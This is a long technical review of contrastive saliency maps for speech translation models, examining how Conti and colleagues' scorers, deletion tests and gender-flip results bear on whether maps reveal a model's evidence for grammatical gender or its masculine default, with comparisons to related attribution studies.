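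It matters here whether the original formula used probabilities or logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. Yin and Neubig define the formula for a generic "model output" and mention the logit as an example when they describe gradient methods. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) published an adapted copy of Yin and Neubig's code with *TDD*, their project on explaining language models. In that copy, the gradient methods use the difference between two logits, while the erasure method uses the difference between two probabilities. The difference scorer that Conti and colleagues tested therefore matches the original erasure method.

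Using logits instead of probabilities would give very different scores. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the same total. That total cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so the difference between two logits equals the log-odds *L*. In the earlier example, the fall in *L* is 0 for the general damage and 6.80 − 0.69 = 6.11 for the shift towards the foil. Large target probabilities don't dominate this measure, but it shares the relative scorer's weakness, since the collapse scores 6.80.

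So the experiment shows a problem with subtracting probabilities, not with subtraction in general. Conti and colleagues report no comparison between the relative scorer and the change in log-odds, which would show whether the logistic function adds anything beyond the ratio. It might help by limiting the influence of extreme masks. A mask that left *curiosa* at one in a billion and *curioso* at one in a thousand would change the log-odds by 20.6, more than three times the shift in the table, while the relative score can't exceed 1. But the change in log-odds would clearly register the rise of *curioso* from 0.001 to 0.009, with a score of 2.20.

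### Where the relative scorer came from

Conti and colleagues took the relative scorer from Jacovi and colleagues, who applied it to text classifiers, including one that decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They studied cases where every content word of the second sentence also appears in the first. When Jacovi and colleagues removed information about this overlap from the model's internal representation, the share of "follows" fell by 0.433 against "neutral" but only by 0.006 against "contradicts". The model therefore used the overlap to choose "follows" over "neutral", but hardly used it to choose "follows" over "contradicts".

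*The Unheard Alternative* describes the formula as a way to evaluate counterfactuals, but Jacovi and colleagues had already proposed using it to rank the parts of an input against a fixed foil, as a saliency map does. They tested it on texts in which they had planted tokens that distinguished the classes, and those tokens ranked highest. This is good evidence because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. However, the test also reduced the model's internal representation to the direction separating the two classes, so it doesn't test the formula alone.

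The speech experiment is new in applying the formula to a model that generates text. This brings a greater risk that the probabilities of the target and the foil both become negligible. With three classes, that can happen only if the remaining class takes almost all the probability, but a translation model can spread the lost probability over thousands of tokens.

Feng and colleagues test maps of language models with the same measure, the target's share of the two words' combined probability. Their program fills in the prompt step by step, starting with the most salient tokens, and calculates this share at each step. The curve would not show whether both words had negligible probability. Conti and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model write a new translation and counting the words that appear.

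### Probabilities for whole words

All three scorers need the probability of a complete word, and many of the words consist of several tokens. Conti and colleagues compared three ways of calculating it:

- **Chain rule:** multiply the probabilities of the tokens.
- **Length normalisation:** multiply them and take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens.
- **Word boundary:** multiply them and apply Pimentel and Meister's correction for whether the word ends there.

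In the *studentessa* example, the chain rule gives the masculine *studente* a slightly higher probability, 0.908 against 0.899. Conti and colleagues point out the same problem with *professore* and *professoressa*. Length normalisation raises *studentessa* to 0.948, the square root of 0.899, and leaves the one-token *studente* at 0.908. This correctly ranks *studentessa* first, but only because it has more tokens. The word-boundary correction lowers *studente* to 0.004.

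An error like this distorts the relative score. Under the chain rule, *studente* is always at least as probable as *studentessa*, so the target's share cannot exceed one half. Here it is 0.498. A mask that made the feminine ending impossible would score 0.498, compared with about 0.996 after the correction.

The choice of method made little difference in practice. The chain rule ranked the foil above the word the model wrote in fewer than ten cases. Even in those cases, the score still rises as the feminine ending becomes less probable, so the patches may stay in much the same order, which is all a deletion test uses. With more than 10% of the spectrogram deleted, all three methods gave flip rates of 50–60% for most languages. Length normalisation did worse for French, and Conti and colleagues leave the reason open.

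Flip rates did not differ significantly between the chain rule and the word-boundary method in any language (p-values of 0.6 or more). The t-tests counted each deletion level as a separate sample, which tends to exaggerate significance, so this result is easier to believe than the very small p-values for coverage, where the absolute differences were slight. The paper reports no significance test for its main comparison, between the difference and relative scorers.

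Conti and colleagues chose the word-boundary method because it gives the right probability in the few cases where the methods disagree. This is a good reason to use it to map a single word such as *studentessa*, where an average over hundreds of words doesn't help.

### Results for French

The main results come from the Transformer's translations into French. With the difference scorer, coverage fell below 20% after the program had deleted 2% of the spectrogram, whereas with the relative scorer, coverage was still above 30% after the program had deleted 20% of it.

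The maps themselves are consistent with this result. Conti and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each kind of contrastive map and the ordinary map, where 1 means the two have exactly the same pattern. The correlation was 0.93 for the difference scorer and 0.33 for the relative scorer. For "I was curious about that, too", the difference map looks almost the same as the ordinary map for *curiosa*, even though it is meant to explain something narrower.

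The relative scorer's flip rate depended strongly on gender. After deletion of the top 5%, more than 70% of the covered feminine words had become masculine. Covered masculine words became feminine much less often, and their flip rate levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may default to the masculine when it lacks evidence for the feminine.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the switch rate among all words, including uncovered ones. With the relative scorer, coverage at 5% deletion was presumably at least the 30% that remained at 20% deletion. If coverage was similar for both genders, more than 21% of all feminine words switched (0.30 × 0.70). With the difference scorer, fewer than 20% could have switched at 5% deletion, because less than 20% of the words were covered. So the relative scorer's advantage on feminine words holds even when uncovered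 words are counted. For masculine words, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 9%, which is too low to show which scorer did better.

In individual cases, a very small deletion can change the translation. Conti and colleagues show an example in which masking the top 2% of the spectrogram switches the Italian translation of "become" from *diventata* to *diventato*.

### Other languages and models

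The relative scorer kept coverage higher than the difference scorer in every language and model that Conti and colleagues tried. The flip rates varied more:

| Model | Coverage with the relative scorer | Feminine words flipped | Masculine words flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, French | Over 30% at 20% deletion | Over 70% at 5% | Levels off near 30% |
| Transformer, Italian and Spanish | Over 20% at 10% | Over 60% at 5% | Not much above 40% |
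| Smaller Conformers, all three languages | Over 30% at 10% | 30–60% at 10% | 30–60% at 10% |
| Larger Conformer, Spanish | Higher than with the difference scorer | About 50% at 10% | A little over 40% at 10% |

Most of these figures are approximate limits at different deletion levels, so they can't be used to rank the models precisely. But for the Transformer, feminine words clearly switched much more readily than masculine ones in all three languages.

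The correlations were also consistent across the models and languages reported. The difference maps correlated with the ordinary maps at 0.86 to 0.94, while the relative maps did so at 0.29 to 0.43. The problem with the difference scorer is therefore not limited to one model or to French. The evidence is still narrow, because every test concerns grammatical gender in a Romance language and the recordings come from one collection of talks. Conti and colleagues say that other tasks would need their own tests.

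The Conformers' flip rates were more even between the genders. Conti and colleagues link this to the models' poor accuracy on gender, and suggest that they may rely less on the audio and more on the words already generated or on the decoder's biases. This would also explain why deleting sounds has less effect on the gender in their translations.

The accuracy figures also affect how to interpret a flip. The target is whatever word the model wrote, so the feminine group includes words that refer to men. If women and men contributed equal numbers of covered words, more than a third of the smaller Conformers' feminine words would refer to men, compared with less than a tenth of the Transformer's. Many of these Conformers' switches to the masculine would therefore correct a mistake. A model that often uses feminine words for men may use the voice differently from one that rarely does, so their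 flip rates may measure different processes.

### How well the results support the maps

The results support the claim that deleting the regions found by the relative scorer affects gender more specifically than deleting those found by the difference scorer. This is weaker than Conti and colleagues' conclusion that their method "precisely discriminates the exact input regions" that drive the choice of gender.

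The case for the relative scorer is that it combines better coverage with frequent switches from feminine to masculine. High coverage alone is not enough. Deleting silence would leave most translations unchanged, so a map that marked only silence would probably have excellent coverage. The correlation of 0.33 shows only that the relative map differs from the ordinary map, and a map of random numbers would differ from the ordinary map even more.

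Interpreting that combination requires a comparison with deleting the same amount of the spectrogram at random. Samek and colleagues included a random order in their test of image classifiers, but *The Unheard Alternative* reports no such baseline, so its figures don't show how much of the effect depends on which parts were deleted. Suppose random deletion of 5% left 90% of the feminine words covered and turned 10% of those masculine. A flip rate of over 70% would then be strong evidence that the map had found something relevant to gender. If random deletion instead turned 60% of them masculine, damaging any part of the recording would produce most of the effect.

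The maps from the difference scorer are a partial substitute, because they show the effect of deleting sounds that matter to the word in general. But deleting those sounds damages the translation so badly that few cases remain to compare. A random deletion that left the same proportion of words covered as the relative map would be more informative, even if it had to remove more of the spectrogram.

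Coverage above 30% could also occur alongside a lot of general damage, since nearly 70% of the translations could contain neither word after 20% deletion. The word "precisely" is too strong until someone reads those translations.

SPES also masks the spectrogram while keeping the preceding tokens of the translation intact, whereas in the deletion test the model generates a new sentence, so the article and adjective can change along with the noun. A relative map for *studentessa* therefore shows which sounds affect the noun when the feminine words *la classica* are already in place. Those words almost require a feminine noun, so its share may stay near 1 under most masks, and the order of the patches may depend on tiny differences.

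*Studentessa* could then have flipped to *studente* because the deletion changed *la* to *il* and the noun agreed with the new article. The test would still count the map as correct for the noun, although the deleted sounds had affected the article. A map can also correctly identify sounds that have a small direct effect on the noun but fail the test because the model writes *la* again. A cleaner test would separately examine the first word in each translation that marks the speaker's gender, since no earlier word of that kind could have determined its gender.

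## Whether a switch reveals the cause or the model's default

Deleting the marked sounds could turn *curiosa* into *curioso* even if those sounds had little to do with the speaker's gender. When a model has too little evidence, it may default to its most common answer. If that answer is the masculine, any damage to the audio could produce *curioso*, so the switch alone doesn't show that the deleted sounds made the model choose the feminine.

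Both explanations allow for a masculine default, but they differ on whether the map highlighted the evidence that overrode it. If it did, deleting other parts of the recording should mostly leave *curiosa* unchanged. Otherwise, deletions elsewhere that do as much damage should be just as effective at switching the word to its masculine form.

There is good evidence for a masculine default even without deletion. Fucci and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a speaker's gender from a translation model's internal representations. They found that traditional encoder-decoder models retained this information, but newer models, which connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through a small network called an adapter, did not. They also found that models that encode little gender information tend towards masculine translations, and that the newer designs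 do so more strongly.

In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti and colleagues offered the masculine default only as a conjecture. Their follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, measured it directly.

### Flips as a filter

The follow-up uses the relative scorer to study which sounds the Transformer and the smaller Conformers rely on for gender. Conti and colleagues deleted between 1% and 20% of the most salient features and based most of their analysis on the maps where this deletion switched the gender. For the Transformer, the gender switched in 40.7% of the Spanish examples, 46.8% of the French and 37.0% of the Italian. The Conformers had similar rates.

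A flip at any of these levels counts, so accidental damage has several chances to produce one. Suppose the program tries 20 levels and accidental damage produces the foil 3% of the time at each. If the levels were independent, 46% of the examples (1 − 0.97²⁰) would flip at least once. The true figure would probably be lower because the levels overlap, since a 6% deletion includes everything in the 5% deletion. Measuring how much lower would require random deletions over the same range, with flips counted by the same rule.

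### The internal language model

A decoder learns from its training translations which words tend to follow which. Its internal language model is the set of preferences it shows when it receives no information from the audio. To measure these, Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros, a technique from speech recognition research. They then compared the probabilities of the two forms of each word:

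Masculine preference = p(masculine) / [p(masculine) + p(feminine)]

A value of 0.5 means no preference. The average was 0.74–0.81 for the Transformer, depending on the language, and 0.63–0.64 for the Conformers. In the training talks, the masculine form made up 0.68–0.71 of the occurrences of the same pairs on average, so the Transformer's decoder exaggerates an imbalance already present in the training data.

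The Transformer often overrides this preference when it has the audio. In one example, the internal language model gives the masculine *diventato* ("become") a preference of 0.85, but the full model gives the feminine *diventata* 0.99. Of the feminine words the Transformer wrote, 86–92% were the rarer form in its training data, so it does not simply copy the more common form of each word.

The audio can still influence this measurement, because the decoder receives the earlier words of the translation, such as *la classica* before *studentessa*, which the full model wrote with access to the audio. This may be why the Transformer's masculine preference was 0.85–0.88 for words it had written in the masculine but only 0.58–0.71 for feminine ones. As with the relative scorer, the preference may also compare two tiny probabilities, since without audio the decoder has little basis for writing "curious"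 at all.

### What the default alone would predict

The measurements allow a rough prediction. Suppose a deletion removed all the audio evidence about gender and the model then wrote whichever form its internal language model preferred. A feminine word would flip if that preference was masculine, and a masculine word would flip if it was feminine. For the Transformer in Spanish, the internal language model preferred the masculine for 145 of the 197 feminine words, so 74% of them should flip. The table compares such predictions with the flips that Conti and colleagues observed:

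| Model and language | Feminine, predicted | Feminine, observed | Masculine, predicted | Masculine, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Spanish | 74% | 60.8% | 7% | 19.2% |
| Transformer, French | 78% | 66.7% | 4% | 24.9% |
| Transformer, Italian | 70% | 52.2% | 5% | 21.1% |
| Conformer, Spanish | 48% | 47.5% | 28% | 33.6% |
| Conformer, French | 52% | 51.0% | 24% | 37.6% |
| Conformer, Italian | 53% | 44.7% | 23% | 41.3% |

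The default could account for all the feminine flips. It would also produce a narrower gap between the genders for the Conformers, as was observed. Conti and colleagues conclude that vocal cues play a larger part in feminine predictions, while masculine ones depend more on the model's internal biases. The figures fit both this conclusion and the rival explanation. The decoder would fall back on its default whether a precise map guided the deletion of only the evidence for the feminine or a crude deletion made the whole phrase hard to recognise.

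The masculine flips are more informative because all six rows have more of them than we would expect from the model's default. The deletions may have removed signs of a male voice, leaving audio that favoured the feminine, which would support the maps. Alternatively, damage to the recording may occasionally have produced a feminine form at one of the many deletion levels.

The observed rates also appear to be grouped by the speaker's gender rather than by the form the model wrote. In Spanish, rates of 60.8% and 19.2% average to the overall 40.7% only if about 227 of the 440 words are in the feminine group, but the Transformer wrote only 197 feminine words. That nearly even split would fit a grouping by speaker better. The women's group would then include some words that the model had wrongly written in the masculine, which a flip would correct.

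Adjusting the Transformer's predicted flip rates for this, using its accuracy on each gender, gives 55–61% for women's words and 9–13% for men's. The men's words still flip more often than predicted. The comparison is less exact for the Conformers, which wrote at least half of the women's words in the masculine.

### Formants, pitch and the word "I"

Conti and colleagues expected pitch to matter most, as earlier researchers had assumed. Pitch depends on the voice's fundamental frequency, which lies between about 80 and 350 Hz. They compared this range with the formant range, from 350 to 2,500 Hz. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels, and their exact frequencies also vary with the speaker's gender.

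For each frequency, they took the highest saliency at any moment in the recording and averaged it over the maps that had passed the filter. The formant range scored higher than the pitch range, with peaks at the two lowest formants. These peaks were at higher frequencies for feminine words than for masculine words.

That shift is weak evidence that the model uses formants to choose the gender. Women's formants tend to be higher, so any map that marks vowels would probably show it. The same plot for ordinary maps, which explain the whole word, would show how much of the pattern is specific to gender. The result also doesn't rule out that the model uses pitch. A voice with a fundamental frequency of 200 Hz also has energy at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, so some information about pitch lies in the formant range.

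Conti and colleagues accept that pitch may play a role. They point out that 99.9% of the Transformer's flips and 99.8% of the Conformers' involved deleting at least one feature in the pitch range. But almost any deletion would include such a feature. If a tenth of 2,000 patches were in the pitch range, deleting 5% of the patches at random would miss them all only about twice in 100,000 tries. It would be more useful to delete only the salient features inside the pitch range, then only those outside it, and compare the flips.

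The evidence about words is stronger. Conti and colleagues used a program to find when each English word occurs in the recording, then scored the word by the highest saliency in that interval. For the Transformer, "I" scored highest in 36–46% of flips, and "I" or a related word such as "I'm", "my" or "myself" did in 43–54%. Another version of the paper gives 17–26% for "I" alone. Either range for "I" alone would be surprising if the scores were random, because "I" is short and taking the maximum favours long words, which have more points to choose from.

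Conti and colleagues propose that "I" works like "she" or "he" in a written sentence. In their account, it shows that the adjective refers to the speaker, and the sound of the voice in that word supplies the gender. This is plausible, but "I" could matter even if the model took the gender from the voice elsewhere in the recording. Without "I", the model might not connect "curious" with the speaker and could fall back on the masculine. The map would then correctly show that "I" affects the gender, even though the model didn't get the gender from the voice in "I".

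### What a flip guarantees

Conti and colleagues call a flip "a guarantee" that the highlighted features are causally involved in the choice of gender. This is true in a narrow sense, because the deletion was the only change to the input and so must have caused the switch.

However, the deletion may have covered up to a fifth of the spectrogram, and perhaps only a few of those patches mattered. The flip does not show that each highlighted feature contributed, or that deleting other features would have failed to cause a flip. It also tests only the deleted part of the map, whereas the frequency analysis averages scores from the whole map.

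Some maps may also pass the filter by accident. Suppose deleting the marked regions flips 60% of feminine words and random deletion, under the same rule, flips 20%. Then up to a third of the maps that passed might have passed because of general damage to the input, and we couldn't tell which ones by looking at individual flips.

The filter made little difference to how often "I" was the Conformers' top-scoring word, which was in 12–17% of the maps that passed and 9–16% of all maps. The maps that failed may have been just as good, with the model's default or a repeated cue preventing a flip. Alternatively, a flip could be a poor measure of a map's quality.

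The filter also skews the analysis toward feminine words, because they flip more often. They make up roughly two thirds to three quarters of the Transformer's flips, so findings about "I" come mostly from them.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Neither study by Conti and colleagues reports the comparisons needed to tell whether a flip reveals the cause or the model's default. Most of these comparisons could use the existing recordings and models. Each would need the same words, deletion levels and definition of a flip as the original test.

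The simplest control is to delete an equally large part of the recording at random. But the shape of the deletion matters as well as its size. Conti and colleagues found that the salient features cluster in time but spread across frequencies, so deleting them may remove most of a short word. Scattered patches of the same total area might do much less harm because the sounds around them remain. A fairer control would be to move the map's mask to another stretch of speech in the same recording.

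If the original mask flipped 60% of feminine words and the moved mask flipped 55%, the researcher would have learned almost nothing from the map about where the evidence was. If the moved mask flipped only 10%, the mask's position would clearly matter. That still wouldn't prove that the map was specific to gender, because the original mask might cover the adjective while the moved one covers a less important word.

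Deleting the regions marked by an ordinary, non-contrastive map would help with this problem. Because these regions matter to the word in general, the two maps should be compared at equal coverage, not at equal amounts deleted. For example, a researcher could delete enough with each map to leave half of the feminine words covered. If 70% of the covered words were then masculine with both maps, the relative scorer's contrastive maps would disrupt fewer words for the same amount deleted, but would be no better at finding evidence of gender. If the figure were 70% with the contrastive map and 30% with the ordinary one, the model's default would be a poor explanation, because both deletions had disrupted the words to a similar degree. The difference scorer's maps could serve as the ordinary ones, but *The Unheard Alternative* does not compare the scorers at equal coverage.

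Another control is to delete the least salient features. If this flipped nearly as many words as deleting the most salient ones, that would be strong evidence against the map. A low flip rate would be weaker evidence for the map, because the least salient regions may be silence, and deleting silence does little damage under either explanation. The lowest scores in a contrastive map can also be negative, which means the feature favoured the foil. Deleting those features should make the model favour the target over the foil more strongly, so researchers should test them separately from features with scores near zero.

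Flips away from a model's default are the hardest to explain by the default itself. If a model defaults to the masculine, it may still produce a masculine word after every trace of a man's voice is removed, so the absence of a flip is weak evidence about the map's accuracy. A switch to the feminine is stronger evidence. If deleting what the map highlights turned 20% of masculine words feminine and matched random deletions turned only 3%, a masculine default could not explain the difference. If both figures were 20%, the switches would probably be a side effect of damaging the input.

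The default can also vary from word to word. The Transformer's internal language model preferred the feminine for 131 of the 501 feminine words in the three languages. Conti and colleagues could compare how often those 131 words and the other 370 flipped, without new deletions. If the rates were similar, falling back on the measured default could not explain all the flips. If nearly all the flips were among the 370, the default would have a large influence, although the maps might still be correct. Some of the 131 preferences may depend on earlier feminine words in the translation, so the analysis should record whether those earlier words also changed.

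### The two French sample sizes

The evidence also depends on which words the two studies tested. *The Unheard Alternative* gives a French total of 975 for the Transformer and *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* gives 355, even though both papers say they kept only covered words about the speaker and left out articles.

The larger number, 975, can't be right for that description. The French part of MuST-SHE has 1,906 marked words, according to Savoldi and colleagues. Removing the 325 articles leaves 1,581, including words about people other than the speaker. The Transformer's coverage in French is about 54%, so 975 covered words would require a starting set of about 1,800.

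The smaller number is plausible. At the same coverage, 355 words would require about 660 marked words in total. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023) reports 560 to 607 sentences with marked words about the speaker, depending on the language, so that total would be slightly more than one word per sentence.

Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The 975 may include articles and words about other people, since 54% of all 1,906 marked words would be about 1,030. Or the discrepancy may be only a reporting error, because both papers give the same gender accuracy for this model, which suggests that they evaluated the same words.

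If the larger set did enter the deletion test, the first study's flips would be harder to interpret. Bentivogli and colleagues separate words about the speaker from words whose gender is clear from cues in what the speaker says, such as "she" or "mom". Deleting "she" could switch a word to the masculine without removing any evidence the model had taken from the speaker's voice.

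## Other checks that an effect is specific, and the difficulty of choosing a foil

Another way to check that a deletion changed only what it should is to measure changes in the rest of the translation, since coverage can miss damage there.

Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, did this with two tests of each word's map. In the first, a program adds loud noise to the sounds that the map marks for a word such as "actually". The recogniser should then miss "actually" but still get the other words right. In the second, the noise covers everything except the marked sounds, so the recogniser should get "actually" and miss the rest. One score combines the results:

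Score = (A − B)/k + (B′ − A′)/d

When only the marked sounds are clear, *A* is the accuracy on the target word, *B* is the average accuracy on the other words, and *k* is the share of the recording's energy that stays clear. *A′* and *B′* are the corresponding accuracies when noise covers the marked sounds, and *d* is the share of the energy it covers.

Trinh and Mandel used 100 sentences from recorded meetings, all of which the recogniser transcribed perfectly without added noise. Maps from their Bubble Noise method scored 6.5, compared with 4.7 for a simple baseline that marks the loudest points between the start and end of the word. When noise covered the least important 89% of the energy, the recogniser correctly recognised 29% of the target words with the Bubble Noise maps and 22% with the baseline.

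Dividing by energy favors compact maps, perhaps too much. A map that covers 1% of the energy and produces a gap of five percentage points between the target and the other words adds 5 to the score (0.05/0.01). A map that covers 20% and produces a gap of 80 points adds only 4 (0.80/0.20). Bubble Noise may have benefited from this, since it did best at the third strictest of 25 thresholds, where its maps mark very little.

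Fucci and colleagues rejected this test because it treats words as independent. Words were not quite independent even in the system Trinh and Mandel tested, which included a language model that scores short runs of words, and the dependence is much stronger in an autoregressive model. Suppose a twelve-word sentence contains *la classica studentessa asiatica*, and noise on the right sounds turns the phrase into its masculine equivalent. If *studentessa* is the target, Italian grammar requires three of the eleven other words to change too, and the test penalises the map for those changes by lowering *B′* from 100% to 73%.

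### Other events in the same caption

Re-scoring avoids part of this problem because the original text stays fixed. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) used it to test maps for models that describe recordings in a sentence, such as "A dog barks while a car passes". The paper's method, STAG, makes a map for each token by combining a time profile with a frequency profile. The time profile comes from the model's internal state at each moment of the audio. The frequency profile comes from removing ten frequency bands in turn and recording how much the token's probability falls. The map for an event, such as the barking, takes the highest value at each point from the maps of the words that describe it.

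To test an event's map, the program deletes the region where the map exceeds an automatically chosen threshold. It re-scores the words for that event and for every other event in the caption. The model then writes a new caption, and the program checks whether any of the event's words reappear, in any inflection.

Cascone and colleagues tested 1,025 events in 400 recordings with the model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B:

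| Effect of deleting an event's region | Result |
|---|---|
| Average change in log-probability, target event | −0.925 |
| Average change in log-probability, other events | −0.562 |
| Target's confidence at least halved | 44.6% of events |
| Target missing from the new caption | 59.5% of events |
| Share of the time–frequency plane deleted | 26.0% |
| Share of the sound energy deleted | 37.3% |

Raising *e* to the power of a log change gives the ratio of the new probability to the original. A typical target token kept about 40% of its original probability (e^−0.925 = 0.40), and a typical token for another event kept about 57% (e^−0.562 = 0.57). The deletions affected the target more, but were only modestly selective. The log change for the other events was 61% as large as for the target, so more than half of the target's loss could be general damage.

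Each event in a caption is the target once and a non-target the rest of the time, so the result of the comparison can't arise simply because some events are easier to disrupt. However, the two averages weight captions differently. A caption with four events contributes four target and twelve non-target results, while a caption with one event contributes only to the target average. Subtracting within each caption before averaging would remove this imbalance. A confidence interval for that difference would also be more useful than the one Cascone and colleagues give for the target alone (−0.993 to −0.858).

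Some features of the test may make the maps look less selective than they are. Events often overlap, as Cascone and colleagues point out, so deleting one may unavoidably remove part of another. The model may also use one sound as evidence for another, such as thunder for rain, in which case the fall in the probability of "rain" is a genuine effect and not damage. And because the earlier text stays fixed, "barking" may remain probable after "dog" even when the audio no longer contains a dog. If "dog" became ten times less probable and "barking" did not change, the average log change for the event would be −1.15, half the −2.30 for "dog" alone.

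The disappearance rate is harder to interpret. At least 14.9% of the events (59.5 − 44.6) vanished from the new caption even though their confidence had not halved. This can happen because a small change switches the model between two similarly likely wordings, or because a one-sentence caption has limited room. The program would also count an event as missing if "a dog barking" became "a puppy yapping". The main paper gives no disappearance rate for the other events, so it isn't clear how much of the 59.5% is specific to the target.

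### Comparing with random deletion

The main paper also reports no results for random masks of the same size. The other events show how the same deletion affects different words, but only a mask in a different place can show whether the location mattered. The random masks would need to match STAG's in the energy they remove as well as in area. STAG's masks removed 37.3% of the energy from 26.0% of the plane, so the parts they covered were louder than average. A random mask with the same area would remove only about 26% of the energy on average, and would probably do less damage for that reason alone.

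A study of images shows how large the effect of random deletion can be. Corradini, Gallegati and colleagues (2026), in *From What to Which*, made maps for descriptions such as "the yellow banana on the left", including the words that say which banana is meant. They covered parts of the photograph in order of saliency and measured how far the original words fell in log-probability. A larger area under the resulting curve means a stronger effect:

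| Order of deletion | Whole phrases | Spatial words, such as "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.310 | 0.151 |
| Centre of the image first | 0.317 | 0.147 |
| The model's attention | 0.386 | 0.147 |
| OTTER, the paper's method | 0.543 | 0.234 |

Random deletion had 57% of OTTER's effect on whole phrases and 65% of its effect on spatial words. OTTER still did clearly better, but its scores would be easy to overrate without this comparison. Corradini and colleagues take the result as evidence that the marked regions are relevant to the model, not as a full causal account of what it wrote. They also don't record whether "left" changed to "right".

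### Disappearance and replacement

Unlike coverage and flip rate, STAG's test doesn't need a foil, so it works for any event a model mentions, and it also picks up side effects elsewhere in the caption. But it can't show what replaced the target. If the barking disappears, the new caption might mention a cough, another animal or nothing in its place.

Making something disappear is much easier than replacing it with a particular alternative. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, measured both by editing a vision-language model's internal representation of a photograph. These edits are not deletions guided by a saliency map, but they raise the same question of specificity. Removing the average pattern of activity across the image made an object vanish from 86.0% of captions but preserved only 14.1% of the caption's other content words. An edit aimed at the object removed it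 from 39.3% of captions and kept at least 47% of the other words at every strength tested. A random edit of the same size removed the object from only 0.7% of captions.

Bhattacharjee also tried to insert a new object by overwriting part of the image's representation with copies of a single average pattern. The new object appeared in 6.7% of captions, while the old one disappeared from 44.0%. Many kinds of damage can therefore remove an object without producing the intended replacement. A switch to a foil that the researcher named in advance is stronger evidence than a disappearance, provided the foil isn't the model's default.

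A researcher could combine the two approaches. For *curiosa*, this would mean counting switches to *curioso* in the new translation and separately re-scoring the rest of the original sentence, except for other words that agree with the speaker's gender, since a successful deletion should change those as well. High coverage, frequent flips and little change in the remaining words would be better evidence of a specific effect than coverage and flip rate alone.

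### Finding a foil in open-ended text

Conti and colleagues could name a foil for every target because linguists had already written both forms of each word. Some other datasets contain similar pairs. Corradini and colleagues found 217 pairs of descriptions that use the same noun for two objects in one photograph and distinguish them as left or right. They used the pairs to check whether the maps moved to the correct object, but "left" and "right" could also serve as target and foil in a deletion test.

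Most generated text doesn't come with such pairs, so Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to construct them in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to explain why language models failed at ordinary benchmark tasks. In one example, a model asked to write a travel itinerary without commas begins "In the land of thy golden halls,". The target is the comma, and the foil, which Tan and colleagues call the contrast token, is "and".

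They used the first token at which the output went wrong as the target. Four large language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published agreement figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56–74% of cases and came within three tokens of each other in 87–89%. So even the location of an error is somewhat uncertain, and the foil has to fit that exact position.

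To find the foil, Tan and colleagues searched the model's ten most probable tokens at that position for tokens that would lead to a better continuation and took the highest-ranked. If there were none, they searched the top ten of a stronger model, and if that failed, they chose a token by hand. Replacing the target with the foil had to lead back to a correct answer. The target's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the target at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil.

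Most failures didn't yield a usable pair:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | No suitable foil found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The rest dropped out for other reasons, such as endless output or the lack of a clear first error. (The published losses don't exactly account for the shares of usable pairs.) On EvalPlus, the bigger obstacle was identifying the target, which failed in 43.3% of cases.

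The recovery rule makes it more likely that the foil is a real alternative rather than another mistake. But it selects an unusual set of failures that a single token can repair. If a small model makes two separate mistakes in a calculation, fixing the first may not correct the answer, so the rule excludes the case. Tan and colleagues suggest that contrasts between phrases or whole steps might handle errors that build up gradually, and leave them to future work. The rule also doesn't help when the original answer was correct, as *curiosa* often is. The foil then has to be plausible but wrong, and there may be many candidates.

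The logit threshold would also affect a deletion test. It removes near ties, which would be the easiest to flip, so the remaining pairs would probably have lower flip rates than the model's decisions in general.

Tan and colleagues tested how much the choice of foil matters by trying three other foils in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.51 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same, which they take as a sign that their conclusions are stable. But the maps all explain the same target, so they may agree because the foil has little influence on them, as with the difference scorer in the speech experiment. Comparing the maps with an ordinary map for the target would show whether this is so.

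Tan and colleagues' own deletion test doesn't settle this. In 60 failures, they masked the most salient input tokens until the erroneous token was no longer the model's first choice. Their chosen method needed 1.7 masked tokens on average and worked every time, which they report as a "fix rate" of 100%. A simple gradient method needed 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. However, the test counts any change from the erroneous token as a fix, whether the model switches to the foil or to nonsense, so it combines what the speech experiment called "foil produced" and "neither". Each case already had a named foil, so Tan and colleagues could easily have counted the two separately.

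### Homophones, pronouns and forms of address

Conti and colleagues see no reason to limit their method to gender and suggest several other uses, but they tested none of them. Each would raise its own difficulties for coverage.

One suggestion is to explain how a model chooses between words that sound alike, such as "plain" and "plane". In a transcript, the target and the foil would be easy to find by string matching. The sound of the word can't favour either spelling, so a faithful contrastive map should mark the context, such as "landed" later in the sentence. This is a good test case because a map that marks only the word itself would be wrong. String matching is less reliable for translation. "Plane" could become *aereo*, *aeroplano* or *velivolo* in Italian, so a program that looks only for *aereo* would underestimate coverage.

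In French, the choice between formal *vous* and informal *tu* also affects verbs and possessives, so "you can take your coat" is either *vous pouvez prendre votre manteau* or *tu peux prendre ton manteau*. A damaged translation might mix the two. *Vous* is also the ordinary plural, so a switch from *tu* to *vous* could mean that the model is now translating "you" as plural, not formal. The program would then wrongly record a flip in formality.

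With pronouns, the contrast is between two things the pronoun could refer to. In "The letter was inside the book, but it was torn", "it" becomes *elle* in French if it means the letter (*la lettre*) and *il* if it means the book (*le livre*). The pronouns work as target and foil only while the nouns keep different genders. If deletion led the model to translate "letter" as *le mot* ("note"), *il* could refer to either. Someone would have to read the whole sentence to decide whether the reference had changed, and it might still be ambiguous.

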